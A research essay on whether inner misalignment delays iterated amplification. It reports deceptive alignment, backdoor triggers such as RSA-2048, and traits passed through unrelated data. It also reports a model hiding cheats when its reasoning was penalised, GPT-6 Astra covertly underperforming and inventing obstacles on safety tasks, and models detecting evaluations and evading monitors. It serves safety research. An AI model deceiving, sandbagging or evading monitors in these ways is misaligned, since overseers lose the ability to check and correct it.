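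The starting point of each round matters in IDA because M already has dispositions from its original training and from earlier rounds. If two policies have the same loss, those dispositions and how easily training can reach each policy will determine which one M learns.

A wrong goal can also enter through a flawed reward. Earlier studies, including a 2025 paper on reward hacking by MacDiarmid and colleagues, found that models that learn to exploit a faulty reward can go on to misbehave much more broadly. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and Mitrani Hadida and colleagues relate their own work to these findings. The approval-based version of IDA seems more exposed to this problem than the imitative one because it pressures the model to win high ratings.

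### Following a fault through the loop

Suppose the third round of the ten-question example produces a faulty M, which answers well in training but has some other goal. In the fourth round, H puts ten questions to it. H's own hour is now one part in 11,111 of the work behind the final answer, so nearly everything in that answer comes through M. The answer then becomes training data for the next model. In the approval-based version, M also helps rate that model's attempts. H also relies on M's help to inspect the new model before letting it take over.

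Asking ten copies gives no protection here, because they all have the same fault and will tend to agree. H still has some control, because H picks the questions, can ask for the same fact in several ways, and can check small pieces without help. H has a fair chance of noticing the fault if it shows up in the answers, but if it doesn't, it can pass from round to round.

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. One entrant described "hidden error amplification". If a sound model can recognise an error, a vote among several copies will almost certainly remove it. But an error too small to recognise goes into every copy, appears in many slightly different forms in the next round's data, and is a little larger after distillation. The entrant compared this to a random walk with tiny steps, in which each model stays close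 to its predecessor while the series drifts away from H.

Another entrant worried about deliberate attacks. An attacker could feed the first assistants material that slightly distorts their beliefs about the world. The distortion would be designed to have no effect until a much later and far more capable model acted on it, so inspectors in the early rounds would have little to find.

A reader of Hubinger's overview of 11 proposals described a more direct threat to the inspections. Suppose the newest model realises that its goals differ from H's and decides to hide this. H asks the previous model to examine it, and during the examination that model comes across the same reasoning, sees that it applies to itself, and makes the same decision. An overseer that was honest at the start has become dishonest during the inspection, and the same could happen to every earlier model that H might turn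 to.

Hubinger accepted that this would be a problem. He replied that a model that would become deceptive on realising something should already count as a kind of deceptively aligned model, so inspectors have to catch it before that happens, which he agreed could be quite difficult. One option he suggested is to verify that each model is myopic, meaning that it has an objective that covers only the answer it is giving now, since such a model should never conclude that deception is a good strategy. Inspectors would then have a narrower property to check, but they would still have to check it from the model's internals.

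### Adding up the risk

If each round had, for illustration, an independent 5% chance of introducing an undetected fault, the chance of at least one fault in six rounds would be 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. Keeping that total below 1% would require a risk of under 0.17% per round. Over sixty rounds at 5% each, the chance of at least one fault would be 95%.

How the total changes depends on what one assumes about the rounds:

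| Assumption, starting from a 5% risk | At least one fault in six rounds | Sixth model is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rounds, faults are permanent | 26% | 26% |
| Independent rounds, each later round repairs half of existing faults | 26% | 9% |
| Risk halves every round, faults are permanent | 10% | 10% |
| One shared cause affects every round or none | 5% | 5% |

Independence isn't realistic, because the rounds share a training method, probably a base model (the general-purpose model that developers start from), and usually the same H. If one shared cause explained all the faults, the total chance of a fault would fall to 5%, but in those cases all six models would be faulty, and no sound one would remain to examine the others. If the rounds were independent, the chance of all six being faulty would be only one in 64 million.

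In the repair case, a faulty model has an even chance of being replaced by a sound one in each later round. If f(n) is the chance that the model after round n is faulty, then f(n+1) = 0.5·f(n) + 0.05·(1 − f(n)), and f(n) settles at about 9%. This is a great improvement if the faults do their damage slowly, but not if a single faulty model can do something irreversible in the round when it is H's assistant, because the chance of having had one at some point is still 26%.

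Later rounds could plausibly repair some faults but not others. Christiano relies on corrigibility, which for him means roughly that a model tries to help people notice and correct mistakes, including its own. If corrigibility has a "broad basin", a model that is slightly off will help H correct it, and errors will shrink from round to round. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suspected that this was a major crux, since without such a basin copying would probably erode corrigibility. A deceptively aligned model is outside the basin, because helping H find the fault would defeat its purpose.

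Another prize entrant gave a mathematical condition for running an unlimited number of rounds without failure becoming certain. If p(i) is the chance of missing a fault in round i, the sum of log(1 − p(i)) has to converge, which means that the risks must shrink fast enough to have a finite total. If the risk starts at 5% and halves every round, the overall risk never goes above 9.7%, but if it stays at 5%, failure is eventually certain. It isn't obvious whether the real risk would rise or fall, because the overseer and the model it has to inspect both become more capable in every round.

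Christiano accepted that M faces new kinds of question as the rounds go on, and that one needs a guarantee about questions nobody can sample yet. He added that most errors are not the kind that matter here. M may guess wrongly about what H wants, as long as it treats the guess as provisional and does nothing irreversible based on it. He was optimistic that a smarter overseer could recognise the errors that do matter and that a model could learn never to make them, but he admitted that this might be the diciest part of the scheme.

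### Reliability amplification

Christiano had been working on the same problem since at least 2016. Joining unreliable parts makes a less reliable whole. If Amp(M) needs ten good answers and each copy of M has a 1% chance of giving a disastrous one, Amp(M) goes wrong almost 10% of the time. He calls the opposite operation reliability amplification, which combines several models that usually work into a system that works more often. In *Universality and Security Amplification* he illustrates the aim with copies of himself. If he felt an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million, a group of copies that could correct each other might give in to it on only one day in a billion.

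In the simplest version, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. Let ε be the chance that a copy is bad. If two good copies always outvote one bad one, the group fails only when at least two are bad, which has probability 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³. With ε at 1%, that is 0.03%. If the good copies can't recognise each other's proposals as good, the choice is no better than picking a copy at random, and the failure rate stays at 1%. The benefit of voting therefore depends on how much better than chance the good copies are at telling good proposals from bad.

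Christiano listed several ways in which this is harder than ordinary error correction, where a machine does the same sum three times and takes the majority result:

- A hard question may have many good answers. If 99 answers are good, one is bad, and copies with different good answers can't reach agreement, voting never gets the risk below 1%.
- A long project needs a plan that the others can continue if the copy that made it fails, so the copies have to agree on a shared plan as well as on the next step.
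- The copies must be about equally able. A brilliant bad member can persuade two ordinary good ones.
- Time spent arguing is time not spent on the problem, so the group gains reliability and loses some ability.

The last point is a condition for the whole loop to work. Suppose a round of ordinary amplification raises ability by Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while a round of reliability amplification lowers ability by Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Developers can combine the two to improve both ability and reliability if Δ′/log(R′) > Δ/log(R). For example, ordinary amplification might add ten units of ability and make failures ten times as common, while reliability amplification might lower ability by two units and make failures a hundred times rarer. After one round of each, the system is eight units more able and its failures are ten times rarer. Christiano thought the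 condition quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing", and wrote that if reliability amplification doesn't work well, cascading failures could be fatal to building a powerful aligned system out of weak ones.

The calculation assumes that each copy goes bad independently of the others. That fits a person with an occasional bad mood better than a neural network with a wrong goal, because copies of one network share whatever goal it has. One reader pointed out that voting is harmful on any question where the model usually fails. If each copy independently has a 90% chance of failing on some question, a majority of three fails 97% of the time. Reliability amplification should therefore help with occasional lapses, but it should help against a wrong goal only if the voters come from training runs different enough not to share it.

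### Do traits grow when models train on models?

The arguments so far leave open whether a trait passed down a line of models would grow, persist or fade. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* ("idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further). They gave a model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and a general tendency to give harmful advice. They had it generate text, trained a successor on that text, and repeated the cycle. Another model scored the trait in each generation from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score rose at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

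With plain imitation, where every successor started again from the original model, traits mostly held steady or faded. In the experiments that trained on free-form documents, a trait grew in 12 of 270 trials (4.4%). Tiny changes could prevent this growth. In one chat experiment, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started from 24 examples but almost vanished when they started from 26, and it never grew in ten reruns with new random seeds. Growth also tended to ruin the model, and the most superstitious one ended up replying mostly in emojis.

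Roe and colleagues got a different result with preference training, in which they trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. When they carried the model's parameters over from one cycle to the next, traits grew reliably under a wide range of settings, and the models often stayed fairly coherent, though their sentences became shorter. Most of the growth disappeared when they started each cycle from the original model instead.

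This is some reassurance for IDA, but the risk may depend on how developers run it. An imitative version that starts each round from a fresh model resembles the conditions in which traits rarely grew. A version that trains for approval and keeps updating the same M is closer to the conditions in which traits grew. The 2018 system also kept updating the same M, although it learned by imitation. Updating the same M is more efficient, but if preference training is a guide, it may also be riskier.

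The experiments tested self-training, with no human and assistants improving the answers between generations. H might notice a trait and correct for it, or might like it and reward it, as users often do with flattery. The traits were also easy to see in the text, whereas a hidden goal would not be. A trait can also be dangerous without growing stronger. Some traits stayed at about the same strength for at least 20 cycles, and a wrong goal that persisted like this would survive all six rounds of the example.

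### Traits in unrelated data

H could try to stop a fault from spreading by reading the training data and removing anything suspicious. That might not work because of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. They told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too, though the data never mentioned owls. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues explain in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that the preference passed between models built on the same base model, but not between models built on different ones, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

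Loving owls is harmless and simple, so Dubiński and colleagues tested more worrying traits. In one experiment, they altered a teacher model so that it always tried to cheat in a chess program, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained only on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the untrained model. In another experiment, the teacher replied in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its numbers did the same for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names. The student had learned part of a conditional rule from data that contained neither the condition nor the behaviour, which is worrying because a rule such as "behave well when watched" might be passed on in the same way.

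In every experiment, the trait was weaker in the student than in its teacher. Some of the stronger effects also depended on training the student on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next words, which carry much more information than the finished text.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why subliminal learning depends on a shared base. Telling a model to love owls shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and the shift leaves faint traces in everything the model writes. A student with the same internals can best reproduce those traces by learning the same shift, which makes it love owls too. Other models represent owls differently, so learning to reproduce the traces doesn't give them the same preference. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only when they trained a small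 set of added parameters, not when they adjusted the whole model. If that holds generally, the effect may be weaker in a full distillation run.

A trait can also pass through ratings alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write invented words or numbers, which a judge model with a favourite animal then scored. The students received only the judge's scores. In 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals, the student's preference moved detectably towards the judge's animal. The effects were small, about a 7% difference in the relative likelihood of the two animals' names, and Kim and Choi detected none when the judge and student came from different model families. In approval-based IDA, a faulty assistant would help to produce the ratings, so it could pass on a trait this way even if it wrote none of the training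 data.

Screening can also fail when someone deliberately tries to get past it. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

In IDA, H's writing might dilute such traces, since H composes the final answer. The dilution would be small in a system like the one from 2018, where a model trained to predict H's decisions took over most of H's work. A team would also naturally build every M on the same base model, and subliminal learning works best when the models share a base. Going back to the original model each time, which stopped most of the growth in preference training, keeps that shared base. Alternating between two unrelated base models should block most subliminal transfer, but the team would need a second model of comparable ability, and either model would still learn from plainly bad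 answers in the training data.

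## How would each round be checked, and how much time would that take?

If a fault can be passed on through data that looks harmless, H can't protect the next round just by reading the training data. Somebody has to examine the new model itself. Hubinger combines imitative IDA with two kinds of examination, one in which developers check M between periods of training and one in which they make the check part of the training.

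### Checking between periods of training

The first kind is intermittent oversight. Before a newly trained M becomes H's assistant, H examines it, with help from the previous version, for deception or anything else that could lead to catastrophe. H can use transparency tools, which turn some of a network's internal activity into something a person can read, and adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make M misbehave. The ten-question example would have six of these inspections, and by the fourth, each of H's assistants would represent 1,111 hours of work.

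If M fails, developers throw it away and try again, or look for another approach. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has called this second chance a "mulligan", after the golf term for retaking a bad shot without penalty. Developers may not have to repeat the whole round. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which Hubinger wrote at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano, suggests having a trusted older model search the saved versions of M for the point where the fault first appeared. Developers would then retrain from just before that point, with a fix. H could search 1,000 saved versions in about ten inspections by halving the range each time.

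All this fails if M can learn to fool its overseer between two inspections. Once M is deceptive, it may start to disguise its reasoning, and H would then find the deception much harder to detect than its first signs would have been.

H has one advantage, because H and the older model together are at least as strong as the system that M learned to imitate. But M can end up stronger than that system if it finds a more efficient way to do the same work, and Hubinger thinks M must find one, or the method would take too many resources. Even an overseer stronger than M can miss a goal that M is hiding if goals are easier to hide than to find.

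Hubinger uses an example from Christiano to show why attacks alone can't rule out bad behavior by M. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has published. M could behave perfectly until a prompt contains those primes. M can check them with one multiplication, but H can't write the prompt without factoring the number. A simpler trigger would be any date later than those in M's training data.

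### Making the check part of the training

Relaxed adversarial training trains M both to match Amp(M)'s answers and to lower Amp(M)'s estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. A higher estimate means a larger penalty, and the next update pushes M away from whatever raised the estimate. This check runs throughout training, not as a pass/fail test at a set moment, so it could steer M away from deception before M has learned any.

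The word "relaxed" refers to how the method deals with cases like RSA-2048. An adversary, also built from M, searches for situations in which M would behave unacceptably, but it only has to describe them ("a prompt containing the factors of RSA-2048"). For each description X, the overseer estimates the chance that such a situation will come up in use and the chance that M would then behave unacceptably. The penalty is the largest product the adversary can find:

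penalty = max over X of P(X) · P(M behaves unacceptably | X)

If a situation has a 1% chance of coming up and M would misbehave in it half the time, the penalty is 0.5%. For RSA-2048, the probability of misbehavior has to come from reading M's internals, because nobody can run the test. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting both count as acceptable, so a well-meaning M should be able to meet the standard without losing much ability.

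Under this arrangement, M helps oversee itself, so if M is already faulty, the overseer is too. Hubinger's write-up calls this the recursion problem and suggests building the overseer from an older version of M that developers still trust. That again raises the question of how far M can drift before the older version can no longer judge it.

The method also lets M lower the overseer's estimate by becoming harder to interpret rather than safer. Intermittent oversight mostly avoids this weakness.

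Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, describes an accident of roughly this kind. In a small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. During training, terms associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats at about the same rate, so penalizing the reasoning probably caused the rise.

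Suppose, as a rough reading, that the 26% rise applies to the number of cheats. If there were 100 cheats at the start, the model would have admitted 89 of them. By the end there would have been 126, and it would have admitted 80. Anyone who counted only the admitted cheats would have seen a slight improvement.

*Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Google as saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors, to keep the reasoning useful. Relaxed adversarial training deliberately does train against a monitor. The comparison isn't exact, because a model can easily change what it writes without changing what it does, while changing its internal activity without changing its behaviour may be harder. But the overseer would need tools that a model can't easily fool by changing only its internal activity.

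*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentive behind such results. A model earns reward for completing a task and loses some whenever an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule gains ten points and being caught loses 100, the model earns more on average by breaking it whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. Further training can then make the model less safe by making it better at avoiding the monitor. A better monitor moves the threshold, but Baum thinks this is still a cat-and-mouse game, and people may not be able to recover from losing it even once.

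Either of the two methods could be faster. Relaxed adversarial training needs far more of the overseer's time, but it trains M to pass the check, so fewer models should fail. Hubinger thinks much depends on whether training on the check makes models more transparent or less.

### Myopia

Both methods get easier if inspectors can check for myopia, the narrower property that Hubinger suggested verifying, instead of honesty in general. A myopic model picks its answer by some fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would answer, and not for the answer's effects. Inspectors would therefore only need to determine whether the later consequences of an answer affect whether M gives it.

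Myopia might also make M more useful. A model that optimized for its future training score might give simpler, less helpful answers, because such answers would make the person consulting it easier to predict.

It is unclear how much easier the check would be. Inspectors still have to rule out a model that would turn deceptive once it had more time or information. Hubinger adds that M might run its own search or learning process while it works, and a guarantee about M doesn't automatically cover what that process produces.

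### Three routes to a worst-case guarantee

A model that behaves well on average can still do something irreversible once. Christiano describes adversarial training, verification and transparency as ways to rule this out. He aims to prevent only "malign" failures, in which the model uses its intelligence to do harm, and not failures caused by ordinary incompetence.

Adversarial training means searching for inputs that make M fail and then training on them. The search ends before it has found every failure. Christiano gives the example of a model whose Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. The twentieth would take 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years. With a thousand times as much computing power, the search would find only about ten more.

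Even if failures are purely random, passing many tests gives only limited assurance. Suppose H starts by treating every rate of misbehavior by M as equally likely, then sees n good answers in a row. The chance of at least one bad answer in the next m is m/(n + m + 1). After a million good answers, that is about 1% for the next 10,000 and 50% for the next million. These figures also assume that M can't tell tests from real use.

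Verification would prove mathematically that no input leads to a catastrophe, but nobody knows how to define catastrophe precisely enough for such a proof. Christiano proposes using the overseer as the definition. If developers had a model they trusted at the first step, they could verify the second model against an amplified version of the first, the third against an amplified version of the second, and so on. One reader objected that a guarantee might take orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that H is very slow to query. Christiano replied that the guarantee might not add many queries if the property is easy to satisfy and the task itself is hard. That seems possible, but it depends heavily on the property being easy to satisfy.

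With transparency, inspectors look inside the model instead. Christiano illustrates the benefit by imagining aliens who breed humans to do mathematics. Judging by behaviour alone, the aliens might conclude that humans will faithfully solve any problem they are given. If the aliens could read the humans' minds, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would leave at the first chance.

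He is hopeful because he thinks training makes a network intelligent only in the parts it exercises. A sophisticated betrayal would need intelligent parts, so those parts must already be active on the training data, where inspectors can examine them without having to imagine every situation in which M might betray its overseers. He also hopes amplification will keep the overseer smarter than the model under inspection, though how large a gap in ability oversight can handle is a separate question. But he warns against simply training away whatever the tools reveal, because many rounds of that may leave only the failures people can't understand.

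Hubinger's write-up also emphasizes transparency. It treats one condition as most critical: developers must be able to find, without too much difficulty, a model that is acceptable and can demonstrate this to its overseer. An opaque model can be safe and still fail the check, because the overseer starts out uncertain and has no grounds for changing its mind. Developers could try to get a readable model by improving their inspection tools, rewarding readability in training, or building the network with its picture of the world and its objective in separate parts.

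In Christiano's rough sketch, about half of the top-level tasks given to the amplified system are attempts to verify that the current model is harmless. Once a model looks sound, developers can freeze it and keep checking it for much longer, and the schedule has to allow for that extra time too.

### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues hid an objective in a model to test whether others could find it. They taught the model about flaws in the systems that score answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit others that training had never rewarded. Four teams then investigated it without knowing its objective. Three had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective, using searches of the data, attacks on the model's behaviour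 and a tool that splits its internal activity into readable features. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

It is encouraging that H would have the same access as the three successful teams. But the game at least suggested to the teams that there was something to find, and some of the evidence was in the training data. A trait passed on through subliminal learning would leave no readable evidence there.

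Besides using the methods in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, auditors can try to make a model confess. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit simple factual mistakes when asked, and the trained models also admitted hidden objectives. Questioning them detected those objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. Models without this training lied, and questioning them scored 0. The auditors recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the objectives, without access to the models' internals or original training data. However, the models had been given their hidden objectives through instructions. A model might be less ready to admit an objective that had developed during training, and one that understood the purpose of the confession training could learn to admit only small errors.

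*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger test, with 56 models that have one of 14 hidden behaviours and deny it when asked. The auditor is an AI agent with a choice of tools. It did best with tools that helped it send varied prompts, and access to the model's internals helped less. Some tools that worked well alone didn't help the agent. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. Models that learned it from example conversations were harder to catch than those that learned it from documents, and stronger training against confessing made them harder still. Nobody will know in advance how a real fault is hidden, so planners can't simply base a schedule on a single success rate from such tests.

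H would also rely on one model to check another, and recent results on that are mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra review records of GPT-6 Astra's actions in a simulated security exercise. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the newer model missed 19% of the records that contained a violation, and 51% when it could also read the older model's full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't explained why or said how many records there were, and other researchers have found cases where reading the reasoning helps. The institute warns that models from one family may share blind spots, and all the models in IDA would come from one family. The older, weaker model would also be checking the newer one.

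A checker may also put in less effort than it could. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra invented obstacles and abandoned working solutions on safety research. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when OpenAI presented the task as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities work. OpenAI's monitors didn't flag most of these sessions. Marcus Williams of OpenAI thinks the model may find such tasks suspicious and be unwilling to refuse openly, and says there is no evidence of a strategy. H would lose much of the assistant's help whether or not the model was acting strategically.

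Models can also often tell when they are being tested. Exame reports that in an OpenAI study, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real coding sessions. In December, the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. A check that works in round one may therefore be less reliable by round six.

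### Six rounds of four weeks

Suppose IDA takes six rounds, each round needs four weeks of training, and each newly trained model has an 80% chance of passing its inspection. Assume for now that inspections are instant and always correct, and that each new attempt has the same chance of passing as the last.

Training alone takes 24 weeks. With an inspection after every round, each round needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, or five weeks, so six rounds take 30 weeks. If developers inspect only at the end and restart from the first round when they find a fault, all six rounds have to succeed in the same run. The chance of that is 0.8^6, or about 26%, so the average time is 24/0.26, or about 92 weeks. In general, n rounds of t weeks with pass chance q take an average of nt/q weeks with a check after every round and nt/q^n weeks with one check at the end.

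| Chance of passing each round | Check every round | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 weeks | 33 weeks |
| 80% | 30 weeks | 92 weeks |
| 50% | 48 weeks | 1,536 weeks |

The last column is too pessimistic for a team that can search its saved versions and restart from the first bad one. But H would still have relied on faulty assistants until the team found the problem.

A team with a three-month lead, the low end of the current lead over open-weight models, could keep it with a pass rate as low as 65% if it checked every round. With a single check at the end, it would need 93%. These figures are averages, and even at 80% with a check every round, there is about a 9% chance of four or more failed attempts, which would take at least 16 weeks and lose the lead.

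Inspections also take time, so how often developers can practically inspect depends on how long each inspection takes. With inspections every four weeks, the total rises from 30 weeks to 37.5 if each one takes a week. Inspecting every week leaves less work to repeat after a failure, which would cut the total to about 25 weeks if inspections were instant. If each took a week, the total would instead be about 51 weeks.

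Inspections also miss some faulty models, and the more they miss, the sooner the project finishes, because more models pass. A team that judged its inspections by how smoothly the project was going would therefore prefer the worse ones. Suppose 20% of new models are faulty and H misses 19% of the faulty ones, a figure borrowed from the AI Security Institute purely for illustration. The six rounds then take 28.6 weeks, with a 24% chance that at least one faulty model gets through. If H misses 51%, the project takes 26.6 weeks and that chance rises to 51%.

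This calculation doesn't apply if the failures have a systematic cause. The training method might always produce networks too tangled to read, or always favour the same wrong goal. Then q is zero, retraining never helps, and the delay lasts until research removes the cause. Hubinger's warning that IDA could lose its lead because networks hardly ever pass the check is mostly about this case.

A team would also need time to tell whether failures were bad luck or had a systematic cause. Suppose it starts out 90% confident that failures are bad luck, in which case each model has an 80% chance of passing, and gives a 10% chance to a cause that makes every model fail. After one failure, the chance of a systematic cause is 36%. After two in a row it is 74%, and after three it is 93%. By then the team has spent twelve weeks on one round, nearly all of a three-month lead, and hasn't started the research.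 Christiano advises treating even one potential catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously reworking the project, at least while there is any doubt about the tools. The research would then start sooner, but the team would sometimes stop for bad luck.

Retrying is also dangerous when inspections are imperfect. If every new model has the fault and H has an independent 19% chance of missing it each time, a team that keeps retraining will pass a faulty model after about five attempts, or 21 weeks, on average.

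## Does inner misalignment delay this method more than others?

A team whose models keep failing inspection will finish late, whichever alignment scheme it uses. So delays from inner misalignment are a reason to prefer another scheme to IDA only if they are longer for IDA than for that scheme.

The delay still matters in a race against developers who skip the checks, but switching to another scheme would help only if its models were easier to align or inspect.

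### Who else has the problem?

Networks with different goals can get the same training score, whether that score measures next-word prediction, human ratings, debate wins or closeness to Amp(M). Anyone who trains a large network to do difficult work therefore needs evidence about its goal besides its score.

In the 2020 exchange about IDA's timing, the commenter who raised inner alignment suggested two possible exceptions: interpretability used as a complete scheme, and whole brain emulation.

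Microscope AI, one of the proposals in Hubinger's overview, relies entirely on interpretability. Developers train a network only to predict a dataset, use transparency tools to confirm that it isn't searching for ways to achieve a goal, and then extract what it has learned. People use that knowledge to make decisions themselves, so nobody has to deploy an AI agent.

Microscope AI avoids having to give a model the right goal, but developers still have to check for a wrong one. They must catch any goal-directed search before the model learns to hide it, using the same kind of tools that IDA needs. They also have to define what counts as goal-directed search, and Hubinger isn't sure that prediction and optimisation can be separated. A network that can identify the best action for somebody probably has to search for it. Microscope AI also needs more from these tools than IDA does, because people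 depend on them to extract all the useful knowledge. Poor tools would therefore delay Microscope AI at least as much as they would delay IDA.

Whole brain emulation is a better exception. A faithful copy of a person's brain would have that person's goals, so nobody would have to train a network and hope it had learned the right ones. (If engineers used trained networks to fill gaps in the scan, this problem would partly return.) But Kokotajlo gave emulation as an example of a scheme that would probably come too late anyway.

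### Eleven proposals and three checks

Hubinger's 11 proposals differ widely in what they train a model to do, but they use just three ways of checking its goal:

| Check | Proposals that use it |
|---|---|
| Relaxed adversarial training | Imitative amplification; approval-based amplification; recursive reward modelling; two mixtures of amplification and reinforcement learning |
| Intermittent oversight | Imitative amplification |
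| Transparency tools, used by people or by rival models | Reinforcement learning among many agents; Microscope AI; STEM AI; narrow reward modelling; debate |

The pairings are Hubinger's own, and he warns that the inventors of these schemes might describe them differently. In DeepMind's original account of recursive reward modelling, for instance, this kind of oversight was optional. So the list doesn't settle whether any scheme has its own solution to inner alignment. But Hubinger was trying to assemble complete proposals, and he had few checks to choose from. Most are meant to rule out either all goal-directed search or any interest in the later effects of an answer.

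The same check can be harder under some schemes than others. In narrow reward modelling, where developers train a model for one limited domain, a person has to use the transparency tools without any help from the model. In reinforcement learning among many agents, the check comes after training. Hubinger thinks it could plausibly catch a model that had learned a crude proxy, but probably not one that was actively trying to trick the inspectors. In debate, one of the models has to defend an answer it doesn't believe, so inspectors can't just forbid insincere arguments. It is also hard to train debaters to spot a deceptive opponent without first producing deceptive models for them to practise on.

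STEM AI, which learns only from problems in science, engineering and mathematics, might be less able to deceive people because it wouldn't know them in detail. For the same reason, it couldn't help with alignment research, while every other proposal on the list could.

### Does IDA have more to get wrong?

IDA involves several distillations, and each one could introduce a wrong goal. This doesn't necessarily make IDA slower than a scheme with one long training run.

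IDA's six four-week rounds take as much training time as a rival method that trains one model for 24 weeks and inspects it at the end. If inspections are instant and 80% of models pass each one, both methods take 30 weeks on average (24/0.8). IDA has more chances to fail, but each failure wastes four weeks instead of 24. If each inspection takes a week, IDA needs 37.5 weeks and the rival 31.25, because IDA has more inspections. IDA would then just lose a three-month lead that the rival would keep. But if longer training runs are more likely to go wrong, the rival's pass rate would be lower than 80% and IDA might well be faster.

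The extra rounds do more harm through faults that nobody notices. In the earlier illustration, 20% of new models are faulty and H misses 19% of those, so a model that passes has a 4.5% chance of being faulty. The rival method involves that risk once, while IDA involves it six times, for a total of 24%. To bring the total back down to 4.5%, H would have to miss only about 3% of faulty models. If getting from 19% to 3% takes years of research, IDA would arrive later than its rival.

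This is the best argument that inner misalignment delays IDA more than other methods, but it assumes that the faults have no shared cause and that the rounds are separate. If the iteration happens within one ordinary training run, as Christiano expects, the number of chances for a new fault would depend on how much the model changes during the run.

IDA also depends on earlier models as assistants, so a faulty model can corrupt its successor's training data, ratings and inspection. Having people judge every answer without help would avoid this problem, but it would work only for answers that people can judge on their own. Recursive reward modelling uses a chain of assistants much like IDA's. Debate needs a second model to find flaws in the first one's answers, and probably a third to stand in for the human judge during most of training. Almost any attempt to supervise a model beyond human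 ability therefore carries the risk of a faulty assistant.

### What might make IDA easier to check?

In IDA, the overseer should never be far behind the model it inspects. Experiments by Engels and colleagues (2025), which measured how well weaker systems oversee stronger ones in four games, including debate and a search for backdoors in code, suggest that keeping this gap small is valuable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, in these experiments, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. If the overseer is an unaided person, the gap grows with every new model, whereas IDA tries to keep it small. This gives IDA an advantage over narrow reward modelling, but hardly any over recursive reward modelling, where the overseer improves in the same way.

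Frequent checks are a weaker point in IDA's favour. IDA offers a natural time to inspect each new model, just before it becomes H's assistant, but developers using any method can pause training and examine the model. Hubinger notes that recursive reward modelling could use intermittent oversight too.

IDA's most distinctive advantage is that its imitation loss is compatible with a myopic model, so inspectors can check for myopia one answer at a time. In recursive reward modelling, the reward may depend on a long series of actions, in which case inspectors could check at most that the agent cares about nothing beyond the current episode. Hubinger thinks this behaviour may be much less natural for a model and harder to verify. He also thinks adding an ordinary reinforcement learning reward to amplification could push the model strongly away from myopia.

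How much this helps depends on what M learns from the person it copies. H has long-term goals and makes plans, so M has to learn something about both. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that models trained to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. So a model may acquire long-term goals even if its training objective doesn't require them.

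Developers may not want to keep the advantage either. Distilling by approval would still allow myopia, since M earns approval one answer at a time. But rewards for long-term results help a model learn which of its earlier steps led to success, and imitation may teach this poorly. A team in a hurry to build capable agents would be tempted to add such rewards and lose some of what made IDA easier to check.

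### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared IDA with six other techniques. They wanted to know whether developers could make AI safer by using several techniques together, which would help little if all of them failed in the same circumstances. They considered seven such circumstances, which they call failure modes. In their table IDA is vulnerable to only two of them:

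| Failure mode | IDA's mark in the table | Explanation in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't pay the cost of safety | Vulnerable | Having a person split up every task is very expensive, and the splitting may eventually become too hard for people |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Not vulnerable | The person who splits the tasks controls which skills the AI learns |
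| Strong deceptive tendencies appear early in training | Not vulnerable | The AIs may be prone to deception |
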